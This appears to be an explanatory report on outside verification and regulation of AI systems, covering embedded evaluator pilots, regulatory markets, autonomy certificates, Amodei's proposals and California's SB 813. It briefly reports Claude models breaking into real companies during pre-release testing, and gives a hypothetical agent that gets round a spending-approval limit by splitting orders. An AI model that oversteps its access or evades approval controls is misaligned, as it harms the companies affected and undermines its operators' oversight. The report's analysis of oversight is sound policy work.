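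OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilot assessments by four organisations, with procedures for employee discussions, disputes and publication. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another of the four, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

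In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot gives them much more restricted access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Because the access is voluntary, OpenAI can also decide how much to offer.

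### Should developers test their own models?

Developers have the best access to their models. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records, rerun a model from the middle of a task and examine its internal activity. An outsider with an ordinary connection to the model can do none of this. This access is a good reason for developers to run most of the tests. It is a much weaker reason to let them alone decide what the results mean, because they can share the access with outsiders, as Anthropic did with METR.

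Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing details of how a company trains its models could help rivals, and publishing tests of a model's biological or hacking skills could help criminals. But outside evaluators can keep secrets, as FAA engineers do when they see designs that Boeing would not show Airbus. The public then has to trust the evaluator's summary, which is still better than trusting the developer's, as long as the evaluator can disclose how much the company made it leave out.

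Developers also argue that outside review cannot keep up with the pace of releases. OpenAI published its reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a three-month review of the first would have ended after the release of the second. SecureBio's work shows that a narrow test can be useful within days. A broader review could examine what changed since the last model, or how the company makes its decisions, instead of starting over each time. Some questions will take longer to answer, and under the American state laws, the developer decides whether to delay the release for them.

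The main objection to relying on developer testing and disclosure is the conflict of interest. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release while competitors go ahead. The company also wrote the threshold and can interpret or change it.

Developers can reply that they have published findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic withdrew its milder account of the break-ins. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the same incidents. A company that only wanted to look safe would have done neither. This candour is good evidence about Anthropic in 2026, but regulators can infer little from it about a developer with less money, more pressure or different managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario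 Amodei, has called for a law requiring outside testing.

Even compulsory testing before release would have come too late for the Claude incidents, because they happened during Anthropic's own pre-release tests. One of the models was for internal research and not for sale. A car in a factory endangers few people outside it, so a regulator can reasonably wait until the manufacturer wants to sell it. An AI model can do harm as soon as its developer connects it to other computers, so whoever verifies that it is under control has to start while the developer is still building and testing it.

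## Proposals for outside verifiers of AI systems

METR and SecureBio test a frontier model only when its developer invites them, and neither can stop a release. Several proposals would give outsiders more authority. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose requiring companies to buy supervision from government-licensed private regulators. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body certify how independently an AI agent operates. The most far-reaching proposal is from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law on outside testing and for the government to have the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

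Suppose a company that makes babies' cots uses an AI agent to buy timber, screws and varnish. The agent compares suppliers, places about 2,000 orders a month and pays for them. It might pay a forged invoice, which would cost the company money, or choose a cheaper varnish that is unsafe for a baby to chew.

### A market for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "human oversight" into precise rules. Governments therefore leave the details to standards organisations, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts. This works well for screw threads and steam boilers, but the committees were not elected to decide questions of values, such as how much bias to accept in hiring software.

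In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number or as a principle. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Companies must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise those that break the rules. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage private regulators to invest in better methods, including AI tools that governments are unlikely to build themselves.

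The government might require that no more than one in 10,000 of the cot maker's payments goes to a fraudster. The company hires a private regulator, which connects its software to the payment records and occasionally sends the agent a forged invoice to see whether it pays. If the agent pays too many forged invoices, the regulator can order the company to have an employee approve every new supplier.

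By the same reasoning as for miles driven without a failure, it takes about 30,000 payments without a fraud to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent meets the limit. The cot maker would need 15 months to make that many. A private regulator with 50 similar clients would see

50 × 2,000 = 100,000 payments a month

and could reach 30,000 in about nine days, as long as the clients use the same agent in much the same way. No single client could collect evidence that fast.

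The varnish is harder to regulate this way, because "safe enough for a baby" is a principle, not a number. Hadfield and Clark allow for principles, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate for driverless cars. The private regulator then has to decide what the principle requires, and the government has to judge that decision, which takes some of the expertise the government was short of.

### Certifying how far an agent acts alone

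Feng and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels by what is left for the user to do. A developer can choose the level separately from the agent's abilities, so the same purchasing agent could operate at any of the five levels.

| Level | User's role | Buying varnish at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee does the buying and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over at any time |
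| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and asks her to approve important steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent buys the varnish while she watches |

To get a certificate, the developer submits the agent to an outside body with a structured argument about its level, much like a safety case. Suppose the developer applies for level 4 and claims that the agent never spends more than 500 euros without approval. An assessor asks the agent to buy 3,000 euros' worth of timber, and it places ten orders of 300 euros without approval, so the body refuses the certificate. The developer adds a daily limit and applies again. If the developer later lets the agent open accounts with new suppliers, the body must reassess it.

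Other developers and their agents can also use the certificate. For example, a timber merchant's sales software could check it before accepting a large order, and ask for a person's confirmation if the buyer's agent operates at level 5.

However, a level 4 certificate does not show that anyone is paying attention. If an agent asks an employee to approve 100 orders a day, spending three minutes on each would take her five hours, so she will probably start approving them without reading them. Feng and colleagues also count an AI that gives an agent its tasks as a user, so one AI could approve another's purchases and the agent would still be at level 4.

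Autonomy is also only part of the risk. Feng and colleagues distinguish it from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent with access to a bank account can do much more harm than a more autonomous agent that has only a calculator. Somebody therefore still has to decide which level of autonomy is acceptable for buying varnish. Without that decision, a certificate accurately describes the agent but cannot show whether the agent has a control gap.

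### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the largest models and the government could block their release. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes the proposal.

The November plan also covers models that a company never sells. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would examine the company's safety practices. If the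 risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block release, internal use or training, under a set procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, compares the evaluators to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside banks, and calls the blocking power close to a "license to train". He reports that Amodei proposes that a qualified agency stop models that reach a given capability level without matching safeguards. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power used for research, but a developer cannot ease such a limit by making its models safer.

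The plan would require a developer to assess a model before using it internally, which is early enough to cover tests like those in which Claude models broke into real companies. But the assessor would still have to notice that someone had left the internet connection open. Similarly, the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not understand MCAS well enough to know that it should.

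Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. SecureBio took 18 days from getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report, so even one fairly narrow outside test might not fit into 14 days.

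| | Regulatory market | Autonomy certificate | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government sets outcomes, private regulators write the details | A published scale defines the levels; a law or customer must choose one | Government |
| Who tests | Private regulator, using the company's data | Developer and certifying body | Developer, then an agency or licensed tester |
| Who verifies | Private regulator | Certifying body | Agency or licensed tester, helped by evaluators inside the company |
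| Who pays | Regulated company | Probably the developer | Probably the government for its own tests, the developer for a licensed tester's |
| Who can say no | Private regulator; government can also withdraw its licence | Certifying body, but only if a law or customers require a certificate | Government |

### Bills and pilots

By early December 2026 no government had put any of these designs fully into practice. California has come closest with SB 813, which its governor signed on 9 September. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. But officials have until January 2028 to publish the criteria for choosing verifiers, so the scheme has no results yet. The governor also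 signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

Developers do not have to hire one of California's verifiers. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme can count as evidence but does not decide the case. A developer might therefore pay for verification to reassure customers or strengthen its defence in court, but one that expects a bad report can go without it.

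An earlier draft of the law, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one for systems that go well beyond the minimum. Technology trade associations opposed that draft. The final law omits the commission and both standards, and has working groups help identify standards instead. California could therefore have a list of qualified verifiers before it decides what an AI system must achieve.

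Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for independent verifiers, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of them and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot. No results from the pilot had appeared by early December. Only Illinois has made outside audits of AI developers compulsory, starting in 2028.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, comes nearest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the draft to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, one from each party. OpenAI published a rival blueprint in the same period. It would write the main state laws into federal law, strengthen the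 government's centre for evaluating models, and stop states from adding rules. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

Congress has passed none of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to act, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). These steps show that a leading company can adopt some of what Amodei proposes, but they are weak evidence about verification because Anthropic decided on the delay itself and no outsider could have ordered it.

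### Competition to be lenient

If companies can choose their verifier, they may choose the one least likely to find anything wrong, as factories in Gujarat apparently did. California's criteria must cover how verifiers are paid. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This bars a company from paying extra for a favorable result, but a verifier that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

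Hadfield and Clark propose that the government license private regulators according to the outcomes they achieve. This could work well for forged invoices. Suppose two private regulators each supervise 100,000 payments a month. If one in every 10,000 payments goes to a fraudster under the strict regulator and five in every 10,000 do under the lenient one, the government would expect to see about 10 frauds a month under the first and 50 under the second. Banks and victims report many frauds, so the government would not have to rely on the private regulators' own figures.

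Judging private regulators by their records works much less well for rare disasters. If five private regulators supervise frontier developers and no model causes a catastrophe for ten years, all five have the same perfect record, including any that never looked at the evidence. The government could compare them only by inspecting their work or repeating some of their tests.

Assigning verifiers at random is another option, but it would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods. Random assignment seems better for frontier models, where nobody can measure the outcome in time. A market seems better for purchasing agents, where mistakes are common and someone usually notices them.

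### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms bend regulation to their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that testing is a fixed cost that large laboratories can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models. He thinks it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

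The cost of an evaluation is a heavier burden for small companies. A $1 million evaluation takes 0.002 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one that earns $5 million. Amodei's plan mostly avoids this problem by applying only to frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. But it therefore exempts smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates.

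Sacks's objection is stronger against compulsory certificates or private regulators for ordinary business agents. Thousands of companies might each adapt the same purchasing agent differently. A certifying body could assess the original once and then examine only each company's changes. This is cheaper, but the same approach led the FAA to examine a new 737 mainly as a set of changes to an old one.

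The companies that propose these rules also have an interest in them. Clark worked for Anthropic when he and Hadfield published their paper, and Hadfield had a position at OpenAI. These ties don't refute their arguments, but they are a reason to keep developers from controlling the standards. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so developers' influence will depend largely on who makes the final decisions.

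*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability works well for the cot maker, which knows how much it has lost to forged invoices and can sue the agent's developer. It helps less when victims cannot trace the harm to the software, or when the damage is more than any company could pay. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and would still allow lawsuits against developers that comply.

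Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is necessary but not sufficient. He criticizes Amodei from the opposite direction to Sacks. He doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make much more powerful AI acceptably safe, and considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a verifier that holds every developer to those practices would approve models that nobody should build.

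### Skilled people and secret information

All of these designs need people who understand AI systems well and don't work for the company under review. Compulsory verification would create steady demand for these experts, and private regulators could pay them more than a government usually does. But new experts take years to train, and some would come from the companies they would check.

A regulatory market would let the government need fewer experts of its own. It might supervise ten private regulators instead of 10,000 companies that use purchasing agents. Its experts would have to be very good, because they would be judging specialists. AI tools could do part of the work, such as scanning payments for signs of fraud. But if the tool and the purchasing agent run on the same underlying model, both might fail to detect the same forged invoice.

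Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Under the framework Anthropic published in June, an evaluator sees the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. She may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size or design, but she is otherwise generally free to publish what she thinks, including whether the developer was right to remove particular passages from the public version. This is much stronger than letting the developer edit or veto her conclusions.

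California's law instead lets a verifier remove trade secrets from its annual report. The verifier must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The report covers the verifier's methods, funding and governance, but does not have to include its findings about the AI systems it assessed, so the public may not learn which systems failed.

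A private regulator may also learn its clients' business secrets. One that monitors purchasing agents for several cot makers would know what each pays for timber. It would need strict internal barriers, since a leak could help one client undercut another or help suppliers raise prices.

### The next update

As with driving software, a certificate is evidence only about the version the assessor examined. If the developer changes the underlying model every week, fully reassessing the system each time would be slow and expensive.

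Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from capability partly answers this. If a new model chooses cheaper timber but still has to ask for the same approvals, its autonomy level has not changed. The certifying body could set out in advance which changes require a new assessment, as the EU's AI Act does for systems that keep learning. But a more capable model might get round the approvals in a way the old one never tried, such as splitting an order, so the body should at least repeat its tests of the limits.

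Continuous monitoring, as in a regulatory market, handles updates better because it always covers the version in use, but gathering evidence still takes time. The private regulator with 50 clients sees about 23,000 payments a week but needs 30,000, so with weekly updates it would never have enough evidence about any one version. For frontier models, Amodei would require a new risk assessment whenever training or internal use begins. This makes sense for large changes but leaves open how to treat the small ones in between.

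The cot maker can reduce its dependence on all of these checks. It could have its bank refuse any payment that is over a fixed amount or goes to an unapproved supplier, and let the agent order only varnishes that a chemist has approved. These limits work the same way whichever version of the agent is running, so the verifier needs to re-examine them only when somebody changes them.
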